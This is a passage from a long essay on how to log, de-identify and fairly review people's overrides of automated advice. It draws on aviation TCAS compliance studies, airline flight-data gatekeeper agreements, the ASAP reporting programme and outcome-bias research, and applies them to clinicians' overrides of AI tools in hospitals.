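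Michalski and Drozdowski thought that Method A might overcount opposite responses, but said that only data recorded on board could show which method was better. The case for Method B is stronger when choosing whom to question, since a pilot should not have to explain why she didn't do something impossible. Method A may still be useful for studying collision risk, because an aircraft that is still climbing is a hazard even when its pilot has done nothing wrong.

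Pilots followed only 24 per cent of climb and descend resolution advisories under Method A and 31 per cent under Method B. An airline with limited time could start by reviewing responses to these advisories, because compliance was low under both methods.

Choosing cases by how close the aircraft came to each other would produce a different list. In the few close encounters involving an instruction to stop climbing, the responses that Method A classed as opposite ended with an average vertical gap of 872 feet, compared with 615 feet for those it classed as followed. Michalski and Drozdowski warned against concluding that disobedience was safer. Many of the "opposite" responses were late, and the aircraft were often due to level off 1,000 feet apart anyway. For climb and descend RAs, correct responses were associated with larger gaps, though some of those averages come from only one or two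 flights.

### What the radar could not record

The radar data do not show why pilots did not follow RAs, but a survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives some reasons. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports the answers of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who had not followed 15 per cent of RAs. The most common reason, given in 45 per cent of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. They responded to 6 per cent of RAs by doing the opposite of what was instructed.

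A pilot who sees another aircraft may have good information that TCAS lacks, or may be looking at the wrong aircraft. IATA and EUROCONTROL tell pilots not to assume that the traffic they can see caused the RA. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the pilot saw, not just that she saw something.

The survey's 15 per cent is far below the 45 per cent or more in the radar study. The two may not measure the same thing, because a pilot who responded late or weakly would probably remember following the RA. Pilots may also forget or understate their own departures from RAs. The explanation about seeing other aircraft only partly fits the radar data. It should apply mainly at low altitude, where closing speeds are lower. However, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, reports no significant difference in responses between altitudes.

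A 2016 incident near Sudbury, Ontario, described by IATA and EUROCONTROL, shows two more gaps. Two aircraft came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude after a captain manoeuvred against an RA. His company's procedures permitted the manoeuvre, so a monitoring rule limited to breaches of procedure would have missed it. The crews did not report their responses to the RAs, so controllers did not realise how serious the encounter was or contact investigators at once. Newer sound had overwritten the cockpit voice recordings before anyone tried to secure them.

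Pilots can also prevent disagreements by switching TCAS to a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found that mode in use on 696 of 122,068 airline flights, not counting short periods or low altitudes. They attributed most of these cases to mistaken selection. A log that stores only advice and responses would omit these cases, so it should also store whether the system was working and in what mode.

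### Three kinds of hospital override

Hospitals use the word "override" for several different acts. When a prescribing system warns that two drugs interact, a doctor can override the alert by continuing with the order. A dispensing cabinet, a locked store of drugs on a ward, normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. A nurse who uses the cabinet's override takes the drug before that review, as happened in a case that led to a criminal prosecution. An infusion pump compares the dose a nurse enters with limits in a drug library, and the nurse can override soft limits but not hard ones.

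Only the doctor has clearly disagreed with advice. The nurse at the cabinet may agree that a pharmacist should check the order but have a patient who cannot wait. A hard limit on a pump produces no overrides, however often nurses think it is wrong. Repeated attempts to enter a higher dose might reveal their disagreement, though. A single override rate for the whole hospital would combine these acts and mean very little.

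Even for one type of alert, the override rate depends on how "override" is defined. If doctors receive 100 warnings about a drug interaction, they might cancel the order in 15 cases, continue unchanged in 60, and in the other 25 keep the drug but lower the dose or order an extra blood test. The override rate is then 85 per cent if it includes every case in which they kept the drug, and 60 per cent if it includes only those in which they changed nothing. The doctors who lowered the dose or ordered a test responded to the warning without following it exactly, like the pilots who are marked down under Method A.

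To judge whether an override was appropriate, a reviewer has to open the patient's record and consider what the doctor could have known at the time. If a patient has taken the same two drugs together safely for years, the doctor may be right to override the alert every time it appears. Nearly all overrides of that alert might then be appropriate, in which case the hospital should fix the alert instead of questioning the doctors.

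### Reasons: codes or free text

Many systems ask for a reason at the moment of the override, either as a code from a menu or as free text. Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, but they limit the answer to reasons the designer foresaw. A technologist whose autologous bag was leaking might find no code closer than "clinical judgement", which would hide a fault in storage. Free text could record the leak, but someone has to read it, and it may contain names or remarks about colleagues that make it harder to decide who may see it.

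A busy doctor also has an incentive to choose whichever code clears the screen fastest. The hospital can check some codes against the care record. A doctor who chose "will monitor", for example, should have ordered a blood test or arranged some other check. If most doctors who choose that code arrange no check, the menu is not a reliable record of their reasons, but this doesn't show that their decisions were wrong.

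Asking for a reason can prevent some mistakes. If the blood-bank computer had prompted the forgetful technologist to explain why she was not using the patient's own blood, she would have remembered to fetch it. But asking also adds the fixed burden that McLaughlin and Spiess described. A sensible compromise is a short list of codes, including "other", with an optional line of text. Reviewers can then ask for a fuller account in the few cases they choose to examine.

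### What an AI override log should contain

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) treats a recommendation, a decision and an action as separate stages in an auditable chain, with a minimum set of fields for each. Suppose an AI tool recommends discharging a patient, the doctor decides to keep him in, and a clerk discharges him by mistake. A log that stored only the tool's output and the discharge would show this as an agreement.

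The fields below follow from that separation and from the gaps in the aviation and hospital records:

| Field | What it lets a reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| The output as the person saw it, with any score or explanation | Whether she rejected firm advice or a doubtful suggestion |
| Model version and settings | Whether a run of overrides began with an update |
| The information given to the model | Whether she knew something that it lacked |
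| Times of the output, the decision and the action | Whether the advice arrived in time to affect the decision |
| Her view before she saw the advice | Whether she agreed independently or changed her mind |
| Her decision and what was then done | Whether anyone carried the decision out |
| Her reason, if she overrode | What a reviewer should check or ask about |
| Whether the tool was switched on and working | Whether a missing entry means that she had no advice |

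The computer can fill in most of these fields without any work from the person. Recording her view before she sees the advice does take effort, but Almog needed that record to see which freelancers switched to the AI's answer.

Recording a person's first answer, before they see the machine's advice, separates two kinds of missed machine error. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a tumour on a scan, she needs help with reading scans. If she marks the tumour but removes the mark because the AI classified the scan as clear, she was right until she saw the advice. Without her first answer, the log shows both cases as the same agreement, although they require different training.

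Collecting a first answer slows every case, and a person who has given one may feel she has to defend it. The first answer also shows how often she defers to the machine, and that visibility led workers in Almog's study to reject good advice. A hospital could limit these problems by asking for a first answer in only one in twenty cases, chosen at random, and could still estimate how often the advice changes people's answers.

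### Reviewing agreements as well as overrides

RAs are rare enough that airlines can examine every one. In data that airlines shared with IATA between 2017 and 2021, the rate was highest above 10,000 feet, at 0.18 per 1,000 flights, or about one in every 5,600. For this reason, IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend assessing all RAs, including those that pilots followed. A rise in instructions to level off, for example, may mean that crews are approaching their assigned altitudes too fast, and an airline that examined only disobeyed RAs could miss it.

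Agreement does not always involve a decision. Some Airbus aircraft can fly an RA automatically, and Airbus Safety First reports that their crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of RAs. Reviewers cannot tell from the log whether those crews judged the instruction to be right or just let the aircraft respond. An AI tool that carries out its own advice unless someone intervenes creates the same uncertainty.

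An AI tool in a hospital may give advice thousands of times a week, so its reviewers have to take a sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 pieces of advice, 10 of the 940 agreements were cases where the person missed a machine error. A team might review every override and a random tenth of the agreements. It would expect to find one missed error among those 94 agreements, and each one it found would represent about ten in the log.

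Such a sample is too small to rely on. If each of the 10 missed errors has a 10 per cent chance of selection, the team has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of finding none. After the chilling effect in that example raised the number of missed errors to 30, the team would expect to find three, but it could also find three by luck if there were still only 10. It needs to combine several months of samples to tell the two situations apart.

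A team can find more errors by reviewing agreements where they are likely, such as those in which a later test contradicted the tool or the person first gave a different answer. These cases are good for learning, but they exaggerate how often people miss errors. The team should therefore keep its random sample separate and use only that sample to estimate the rate. It should also tell staff that it reviews agreements, so that they do not think it reviews only overrides.

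### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Companies that supply such systems, and organisations that use them, must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

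These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act, and the National Law Review reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment and credit assessment, while high-risk AI in medical devices falls under the later date.

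The Act specifies minimum log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. It does not expressly require logs of other high-risk systems to record the person's first view, decision or reason. A hospital's log could therefore meet the Act's requirements without showing when staff overrode the system.

Six months may also be too short for a hospital to learn from its log. If a doctor overrides a tool that recommends a biopsy, a year may pass before anyone knows whether the patient had cancer. If the hospital has deleted the log by then, it can't tell whether the override was justified. Keeping every entry for years would solve that problem but give managers and lawyers more time to use the record in ways nobody intended when staff made their decisions. A hospital can reduce that risk by setting each tool's retention period according to how long its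 answers take to check.

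## Keeping names apart from the data

A retention period limits how long managers and lawyers can use a log against staff. Airlines also limit who can identify the crew of a recorded flight. They may keep flight data for long-term analysis, but they soon delete the information that links it to the crew, and until then only the gatekeeper can use that information.

### From the aircraft to the gatekeeper

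Suppose an airliner banks to 62 degrees while turning towards an airport. In its 2004 guidance, the FAA gives the example of an airline that counts every bank beyond 45 degrees but may contact the crew once the angle reaches 60. The guidance also includes a sample plan for a flight-data programme. Under a plan of that kind, the recording goes through these steps:

1. Maintenance staff collect the recording from the aircraft and send it to the FOQA office. Airlines do this every 3 to 20 days, unless the aircraft transmits its data by wireless link.
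2. Software compares the recording with the airline's limits and flags the steep bank. It also hides details that could identify the crew.
3. An analyst checks whether the event is real. If a sensor failed, the event comes out of the database.
4. If the event is real but the recording does not explain it, the monitoring team can ask for a conversation with the crew. Nobody may approach a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees.
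5. The gatekeeper looks up the crew and speaks to them.
6. Seven business days after the recording reached the office, the airline permanently removes the identifying details. From then on, even the gatekeeper cannot find the crew.
7. The monitoring team combines the remaining data with data from other flights and reports the trends to the training, operations and maintenance departments.

The deadline is seven business days, or 9 to 11 calendar days, after the office receives the recording. If the recording spent 20 days on the aircraft, the gatekeeper may be calling about a flight from a month earlier. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, crews sometimes forget the flight or remember it quite differently from what happened. The gatekeeper can then invite them to watch a replay.

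The monitoring team in the sample plan meets once a month. Most links to names would expire between meetings, so the analyst and the gatekeeper would have to decide whether to call the person involved without waiting for the team. A hospital that combined a seven-day limit with a monthly committee would lose the chance to question most of the clinicians whose cases it discussed.

Many US airlines have accepted some version of this procedure. The FAA had approved 14 programmes by June 2004, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In its *Supporting Statement A*, filed in 2026 to renew its collection of the data, the FAA counts 57 existing programmes and expects 12 new ones over three years, for a total of 69. It also mentions 4 programmes awaiting approval, which must be either among the 12 or left out of the total. The only public comment came from the Air Line Pilots Association, the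 main US pilots' union, which supported the programme. The growth in programmes and the union's support suggest that pilots find the arrangement tolerable, though neither proves that gatekeepers always keep the names secret.

### What European airlines have to agree

A US airline can choose whether to run a FOQA programme. In the European Union, according to EASA, an airline with aircraft above 27,000 kilograms must have a flight-data monitoring programme to obtain and keep its operating certificate. The UK version of the rule, the CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, requires the programme to be non-punitive and to have adequate safeguards for the sources of the data, but it does not mention a gatekeeper.

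The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* calls for a written procedure, signed by all parties, to prevent disclosure of crew identity. According to Sassofia (2016), a training company that reproduces the guidance, either the union or the crews themselves may nominate their signatories, so an airline without a union can still have an agreement. The procedure must also define when a pilot should receive remedial training and when the airline may withdraw confidentiality. An Oman CAA checklist gives gross negligence and a significant continuing safety concern as examples of grounds for withdrawal.

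Under the European guidance, airlines should keep the full dataset until they have finished reviewing and acting on it, rather than for a fixed number of days, and then keep a reduced version for studying trends. This prevents the data on a difficult case from expiring before anyone has understood it, which could happen under the US sample plan. But a slow review leaves the crew exposed for longer, so an agreement based on this guidance also needs a deadline for reviews.

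IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023) gives airlines and unions a complete draft agreement. Because IFALPA represents pilots, the template shows what they would like an airline to sign. Under it, the airline can learn a crew's identity only if every member of the review group, including the pilots' representative, agrees. That representative then tells the crew and offers to accompany them to any interview. The template also recommends that the airline's chief executive or president sign the agreement, which makes it harder for lower-level managers to ignore.

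European airlines will soon have to revisit these agreements. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) describes guidance changes that bring the procedure for protecting crew identity under an airline's internal compliance checks and align that protection with the principles that protect people who report safety events. The changes narrow the gap that European law seems to leave for events recorded only by a machine, but they apply only to flight data and don't cover other records, such as a hospital's override log.

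The changes apply two years after publication, partly because airlines may need to renegotiate with their crews. DroneXL (2026), an aviation news site, dates the underlying decisions to late 2025, so airlines have until about late 2027.

### Who should hold the names

Air France signed an agreement with its pilots' unions in 1974, but until 1987 it had no trusted third party to hold the names. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that during those 13 years the airline's policy was not to discuss with crews why an event had occurred. The airline could protect pilots this way, but it had to guess at their reasons.

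A union gatekeeper makes such conversations possible because the pilot is talking to someone who cannot discipline her. Edmond Soliday, a former head of safety at United Airlines, told the Foundation that pilots who expect unfair punishment begin to "manage the disc" instead of the flight. He was describing this chilling effect from experience, not from a study. If he is right, the gatekeeper's independence affects how pilots fly as well as what they later admit.

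A union gatekeeper, however, may protect a member who needs help or is dangerous. A gatekeeper from the safety office would feel less loyalty to the pilot and could follow up more quickly, but works for the employer whose discipline the pilot fears. TAM Brazilian Airlines chose four company pilots to analyse the data, and required captains to review the most serious events with designated pilots who kept their identities confidential. A written agreement and a letter from the company's president set limits on the use of the data. TAM said the most serious events fell by 82 per cent under the programme. Confidentiality may have helped, but the airline was also reviewing events with captains and teaching pilots about the limits, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to confidentiality.

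IFALPA accepts that one person in a small organisation may have to do several jobs, but under its template the pilots' representative can never also be a manager who oversees pilots. A hospital could apply the same rule by excluding from the gatekeeper role anyone who writes appraisals, assigns shifts or decides on contracts. Where clinicians have no union, they could elect a gatekeeper from another department, who would know enough medicine to ask good questions but would not work beside the people concerned.

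### Trainers and repeated events

Trainers can do most of their work without names. If many crews bank too steeply at one airport, the airline can add that approach to everyone's simulator training. IFALPA's template therefore includes a trainer in the review group, which receives the data without identities.

When a pilot needs extra training, the instructor has to know who the pilot is. The template requires the airline to keep this training confidential and not use it to discipline or evaluate the pilot. The programme's database records the training without the pilot's name, and nothing goes into the pilot's personal file. The latest EASA changes also clarify what flight-data staff may give to the person in charge of an alternative training programme, which an airline designs around its own operations.

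Deleting names early makes it hard to notice when the same pilot keeps having the same problem. Five steep banks in a year then look the same whether five crews flew them or one. Yet an airline can't lift confidentiality for a continuing safety concern unless someone knows that the events involve the same pilot. One solution is for the gatekeeper to keep a private count of each pilot's events, without flight details, after the link to each flight is deleted.

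Even a correct count can mislead. Suppose 600 pilots are equally skilled and have 300 events between them in a year, an average of 0.5 each. If the events occur independently, the chance that a given pilot has three or more is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) = 0.014.

About nine of the 600 would therefore have at least three events by luck alone. Pilots who often fly to a difficult airport would have more events. The gatekeeper can use the count to decide whom to call, but it is poor evidence that a pilot is unsafe.

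IFALPA's template sets out a response in stages. The pilots' representative can call the pilot, ask for a written safety report or arrange a voluntary meeting with the safety manager. The group can also ask the pilot to undergo training. It can vote to identify the pilot only as a last resort, and the vote must be unanimous, so the pilots' representative has a veto. The template says the union will normally agree in the interest of safety, but it provides no way to settle a refusal. An agreement could add one by sending a deadlocked case, with the name still withheld, to an outside pilot whom both sides accept.

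Under the template, the group should also monitor how many calls the representative makes, because too many would reduce their value. If a hospital's gatekeeper called clinicians about every override, they would soon give short answers, even if the gatekeeper asked kindly.

### How names return to the data

An airline's roster shows who flew each aircraft on each date, so a date and an aircraft number identify a crew almost as well as their names do. The FAA therefore counts data as de-identified only if nothing in them could lead to a particular flight, date or crew. IFALPA warns that details that are harmless separately may identify someone when combined, and tells each airline and union to agree on what counts as identifiable.

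Analysts often need those same details to understand an event. To find out whether gusts caused a hard landing, for example, someone has to match the landing with the weather at that airport and time. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008) describes how a US programme that pools data from several airlines solved this. A NASA system linked airport weather to the flight data without showing analysts the flight number, airline or pilot. The links to identities stayed on a trusted third party's server, and the airlines kept their original data. A hospital could similarly add "busy shift" or "older scanner" to a case before removing its time and place.

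Managers may bypass the gatekeeper by getting the data for another purpose. Under the FAA's sample plan, maintenance engineers keep data for as long as the manufacturers' warranties require. If their copy still includes the date and aircraft number, deleting the identities in the FOQA office will not protect the crew. The UK CAA's guidance calls for a procedure to prevent disclosure when maintenance staff use the data, and EASA now recommends similar protection whenever anyone uses flight data outside the monitoring programme.

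Protection can also end when the agreement does. A US airline may close its FOQA programme at any time, and IFALPA's template lets either side revoke the agreement after a proven misuse of data or breach of confidentiality. The threat of revocation gives the airline a reason to comply, since it would lose the pilots' cooperation. But the template has no rule for the identifiable data the airline holds when the agreement ends. A better agreement would continue to protect all data collected while it was in force. Removing identities early also helps, because an airline that does so after seven business days can expose only the pilots of its most recent flights.

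An FAA manager told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2004 that no approved programme had permanently closed or lost its approval. The statement covered only 14 programmes, most of them young, and a programme can survive even after a manager learns a name. AOPA describes the arrangement as an honour system and warns that compromising even one person could put it at risk.

### Twelve radiologists, two of them on Sunday nights

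A hospital department is often so small that its statistics identify people. Suppose twelve radiologists use an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head scans. Two of them, Dr Shah and Dr Lowe, share all the Sunday nights, and both are among the eight who cover the other nights. Over three months, the log contains these invented figures:

| Shift | Radiologists | Scans read with the AI | Overrides |
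|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 12 | 2,400 | 96 (4%) |
| Weekend days | 10 | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| Nights except Sunday | 8 | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Sunday nights | 2 | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| All shifts | 12 | 3,600 | 166 (5%) |

If the hospital published this table, everyone in the department would learn that Shah and Lowe override the tool about three times as often as their colleagues. If Shah remembered overriding it 3 times on Sunday nights, she could also work out that Lowe did so 12 times. Waiting for more data would not help, since a year of Sunday nights would still come from the same two people.

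Leaving the Sunday row blank does not solve the problem either. The other three rows add up to 151 overrides, so anyone can subtract that from the total of 166 and recover the missing 15. The hospital could instead combine all nights into one row, with eight radiologists, 700 scans and 45 overrides (6 per cent). It would have to use the combined row in every later report on the same period, because even one table showing the other nights separately would allow the same subtraction.

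The hospital could then release its figures as follows:

| Figures | Who may see them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the whole department | Everyone | All twelve radiologists contributed |
| Totals by shift, with all nights combined | Everyone | At least eight radiologists contributed to each row |
| Totals by shift, with Sunday nights separate | Review team | One row describes two known people |
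| Overrides by date and shift | Gatekeeper | The rota shows who was working |
| Overrides by code, such as "Radiologist 7" | Gatekeeper | The pattern of shifts can reveal who has the code |

Codes can still identify people. If Radiologist 7 has an entry for a Sunday night when Lowe was on holiday, the code must belong to Shah, and her colleagues can then identify all her other entries. Requiring a minimum number of people per row, such as five, prevents the most obvious disclosures but not all of them. For example, a combined night row with no overrides would reveal that none of the eight radiologists had made one.

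Combining the nights also hides the high rate on Sundays, which is the most interesting result. That rate may come from two unusually sceptical radiologists, or from a scanner that the hospital uses only on Sunday nights and whose images the AI reads badly. The review team needs the separate row to investigate. If the scanner is the cause, the team can tell everyone about the fault without publishing the count.

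Pooling data with other hospitals would allow wider publication. If ten hospitals each had two radiologists on Sunday nights, a combined figure would cover twenty people. The Flight Safety Foundation planned a similar arrangement for companies with only one or two aircraft, in which an outside firm would combine their data and remove identities. It also hoped that a company could compare its own aircraft with the rest of the fleet. For a company with two pilots, that comparison would have the same problem as the Sunday-night figures, because the company's own results would describe just those two people.

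### The care record and the review record

An airline can remove the crew's names from flight data because the next crew does not need them to fly the aircraft, but a hospital cannot remove names from its *care record*, the named record of what staff did for a patient. If Lowe overrides the AI at 2 a.m. and reports that a scan shows no bleeding, the surgeon who sees the patient at 7 a.m. may need to ring him. If the hospital removed his name after seven business days, a later doctor might also be unable to find out why Lowe read the scan as he did.

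The hospital therefore needs a *review record*, a separate extract that it makes to learn from the case. The gatekeeper, or an assistant who answers to the gatekeeper, copies the AI's output, the model version, Lowe's decision and enough clinical detail for reviewers to judge it. The extract replaces his login with "radiologist" and the exact time with "night". It also replaces the patient's number with a random case number, because anyone with access to the care record could use the patient's number to find Lowe's name.

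Free text needs closer attention because a note such as "discussed with Anna in theatre, who agreed" identifies a colleague and perhaps the night. The gatekeeper has to rewrite it as "discussed with a surgeon, who agreed", which keeps what matters to the reviewers.

The gatekeeper also keeps a key that matches each case number to a patient. The gatekeeper may need to keep it far longer than an airline keeps its link to a crew, because a later scan or operation may be the first proof of which side was right. The gatekeeper can then add the result to the extract and destroy that case's entry in the key. The conversation with Lowe should not wait for the result, because within a few days he will remember more and will not yet know how the patient fared, which could change his account.

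The two records need different access rules. Staff treating the patient can open the care record but not the extract, while reviewers can open the extract but should not look up the patient. Only the gatekeeper and any assistant need both, and the hospital should regularly check who has opened each one. It should also check the AI tool, because a supplier dashboard that ranks clinicians by override rate would let a manager bypass the extract. The hospital has to switch off any such dashboard or restrict it to the gatekeeper.

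These rules do not hide information that is already in the care record. A manager with a legitimate reason to read Lowe's report may see that he disagreed with the AI, and if the patient comes to harm, the hospital will need to know who was involved. Access settings also do not protect the extract from a court order. The hospital can promise Lowe that the reviewers will not learn his name from the extract, but it should not tell him that his override is anonymous.

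## Hearing the person and judging the override

When the gatekeeper rings Dr Lowe about the scan he read at 2 a.m., the log contains the AI's output and his decision, but not his reason. He may have seen that the patient moved in the scanner, recognised an old calcium deposit that the AI flagged as fresh blood, or clicked the wrong box. Reviewers who start from the log entry have to guess which happened, and may become attached to their guess before they speak to him. The review should therefore start with his account.

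The gatekeeper can ask what he saw on the screen, what else he knew about the patient, what he expected to happen next and what else he was dealing with. Unlike "Why did you ignore the AI?", these questions don't assume that he noticed the AI's output. His answers will be imperfect too, since people forget details and prefer explanations that reflect well on them. Reviewers can check some of what he says against the care record, such as whether he opened the patient's earlier scan.

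### The Aviation Safety Action Program

US airlines hear such accounts through a formal procedure called the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). An employee voluntarily reports a mistake or a hazard, and a committee decides how to respond. According to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), American Airlines started the first programme in 1994, and more than 70 operators had nearly 170 programmes by the end of 2008.

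The committee consists of a manager from the company, a representative of the employees and an inspector from the FAA. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a report goes through these steps:

1. The employee files the report, and the programme's manager sends it to the committee, with or without the name.
2. The committee decides whether to accept it. Since 2018, US law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it.
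3. The committee investigates and may interview the employee.
4. Its members agree on any corrective action, such as training, mentoring or counselling. They can also recommend changes to the company's procedures.
5. Once the employee has completed the corrective action, the committee closes the report. The FAA takes no action against the employee, and the company should keep the matter out of personnel files and official training records.

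The committee works by consensus, so all three members must accept a decision, though none has to think it the best one. Their employers and unions are not supposed to overrule them. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector alone decides whether to accept the report. IFALPA's template for flight data has no such rule for breaking a deadlock. Hospital regulators do not normally sit on review committees, so a hospital that wanted a similar rule would have to name an outsider in advance.

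The committee excludes a report if it involves:

- possible criminal activity, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification;
- reckless conduct, meaning gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it;
- intentional conduct, meaning that the person knew the act was against a regulation or otherwise prohibited;
- an event outside the person's employment.

It may also exclude a repeat of a violation that it has already tried to correct in the same person.

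The exclusion of intentional conduct matters most for overrides. A pilot who forgets an altitude restriction can expect protection, but one who knowingly disobeys a resolution advisory may not. The FAA makes a narrow exception for pilots who depart from the rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. In those cases, the committee should consider whether the departure may have been the safest course. A hospital that copied the exclusion without the exception would reject accounts from staff who broke a rule because following it was dangerous.

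An ASAP review starts with an employee's report, while an override review starts with a computer's log entry. The closest ASAP equivalent is when one employee's report implicates a colleague who has not filed one. The committee can invite the colleague to report, and it then gives that report the same consideration as the first. If the colleague doesn't respond in time, the committee refers the possible violation to the FAA. A gatekeeper could send a similar invitation, but it would feel like a threat if not responding had a similar consequence.

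Under the FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026), a corporation can cover all its employees with a single ASAP agreement, but each of its airlines or repair stations still needs its own three-party committee.

### Four programmes that lapsed

Pilots at four US airlines stopped taking part in ASAP between 2006 and 2008 after disputes about how their employers treated people who reported. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes the disputes.

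Delta's pilots left first, in December 2006. Their union objected when the airline gave an extra check ride, in which an instructor tests a pilot's flying, to pilots who had filed reports. Delta's managers told the auditors that the union also opposed interviewing these pilots. According to the Air Line Pilots Association, many pilots elsewhere also saw extra checks and simulator training as punishment. Staff may see a conversation or a training session as punishment even when the organisation regards it as help.

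American's programme ended in October 2008. The airline and its union could not agree on limits to the airline's power to discipline pilots over events they had reported but it had also learned of independently. NBC DFW reported that the union accused American of disciplining captains for inadvertent lapses. The FAA's 2020 rules still let a company discipline people using information it obtained independently of their reports.

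This leaves much the same gap as the European regulation, because an override log is itself an independent source. A nurse has little reason to explain an override unless the hospital's promise covers the log entry as well as her explanation.

Comair's programme ended in October 2008, and US Airways' pilots also left late that year. The US Airways union said it had reached an impasse with the company over whether pilots could report without fear of discipline. Its spokesman conceded that no pilot had been disciplined over a report, according to Cranky Flier's *US Airways Pilots End ASAP Participation* (2008), a post on an airline blog. The possibility of punishment was apparently enough to make the union withdraw.

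Discipline may not have been the only reason American's programme ended. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) reports that it ended during contract negotiations, when each side had reasons to put pressure on the other. The programme was also easy to abandon because it expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to continue it. A safety manager at American told AeroSafety World that the problems would probably not have arisen without this rule. The safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association defended some form of renewal, arguing that the programmes depend on trust, which new people have to establish again.

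All four programmes returned. Delta announced a revised agreement in January 2009, and FlightGlobal reported that US Airways and its pilots had also agreed to resume theirs. American restored its programme that March, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), and BizJournals' *Comair Reinstates Safety Program* reported an agreement at Comair. The FAA has since replaced expiry with a review every two years, but any party can still withdraw at any time and for any reason.

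The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also found the opposite problem, that some people treated ASAP as an amnesty. In FAA surveys, 50 per cent of respondents reported this perception in 2005, 16 per cent in 2006 and 25 per cent in 2007. The surveys were small. The 2006 survey had only 12 participants, so its 16 per cent probably represents two people. In interviews, committee members were often reluctant to recommend any corrective action when the person's own report was the only evidence, because they feared discouraging others from reporting. An organisation can reduce both problems by stating before the first case which responses it regards as learning and which as discipline, and by getting staff representatives to agree.

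### Judging a decision after a bad outcome

Even a committee that has heard the person's account may judge the decision unfairly if it knows how the case ended. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead.

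The odds favoured the operation. Even if the higher life expectancy applied only to survivors, the man could expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. Students who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision 0.85 on average. When they read that he had died, they rated the same decision −0.05.

Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*, judging a decision by its outcome when the outcome is no evidence of the decision's quality. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons and the failed one higher in 9 per cent. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the bias.

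A larger replication supports this. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The outcome changed their ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, though the comparison is rough because the calculation differs between the two designs. People who said that outcomes should not count still showed the bias, at 0.64 standard deviations, so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

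Specialists show a similar bias. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when they made temporary harm permanent, and rose by 28 points when they made permanent harm temporary.

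*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce an effect of chance outcomes on people's judgments of how ethical a decision was. Judging whether a decision was ethical is different from judging whether it was sound, but the result is a reason not to assume that outcomes distort every kind of review equally.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. If a patient collapses an hour after a nurse dismissed an alert, it becomes more likely that she could have seen signs of trouble. But once reviewers have established what she saw, they can learn nothing more about the quality of her decision from the collapse. Hearing her account therefore removes the main legitimate reason for judging her by the outcome.

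Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. A reviewer might accept that a nurse should act on the odds and still believe, wrongly, that the odds of collapse were obvious. Seeing the values that were on her screen at the time can help correct this.

The safest procedure is for reviewers to write down their judgment of the decision before they learn what happened to the patient. The gatekeeper first takes the person's account and lists what the person knew when making the decision. This works only if reviewers also see similar cases that ended well, because if every case ended badly, they can guess the outcome. In a small department where everyone has heard about the patient, the hospital may need reviewers from elsewhere.

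### Tools for classifying conduct

Reason, Marx and the English health service each offer a way to decide whether a person's conduct deserves support, training or discipline. Reason's *culpability tree*, from his 1997 book, is a series of questions:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? If so, was there a medical reason?
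3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? A breach of a good procedure may be reckless, while the organisation bears much of the responsibility for a breach of a bad one.
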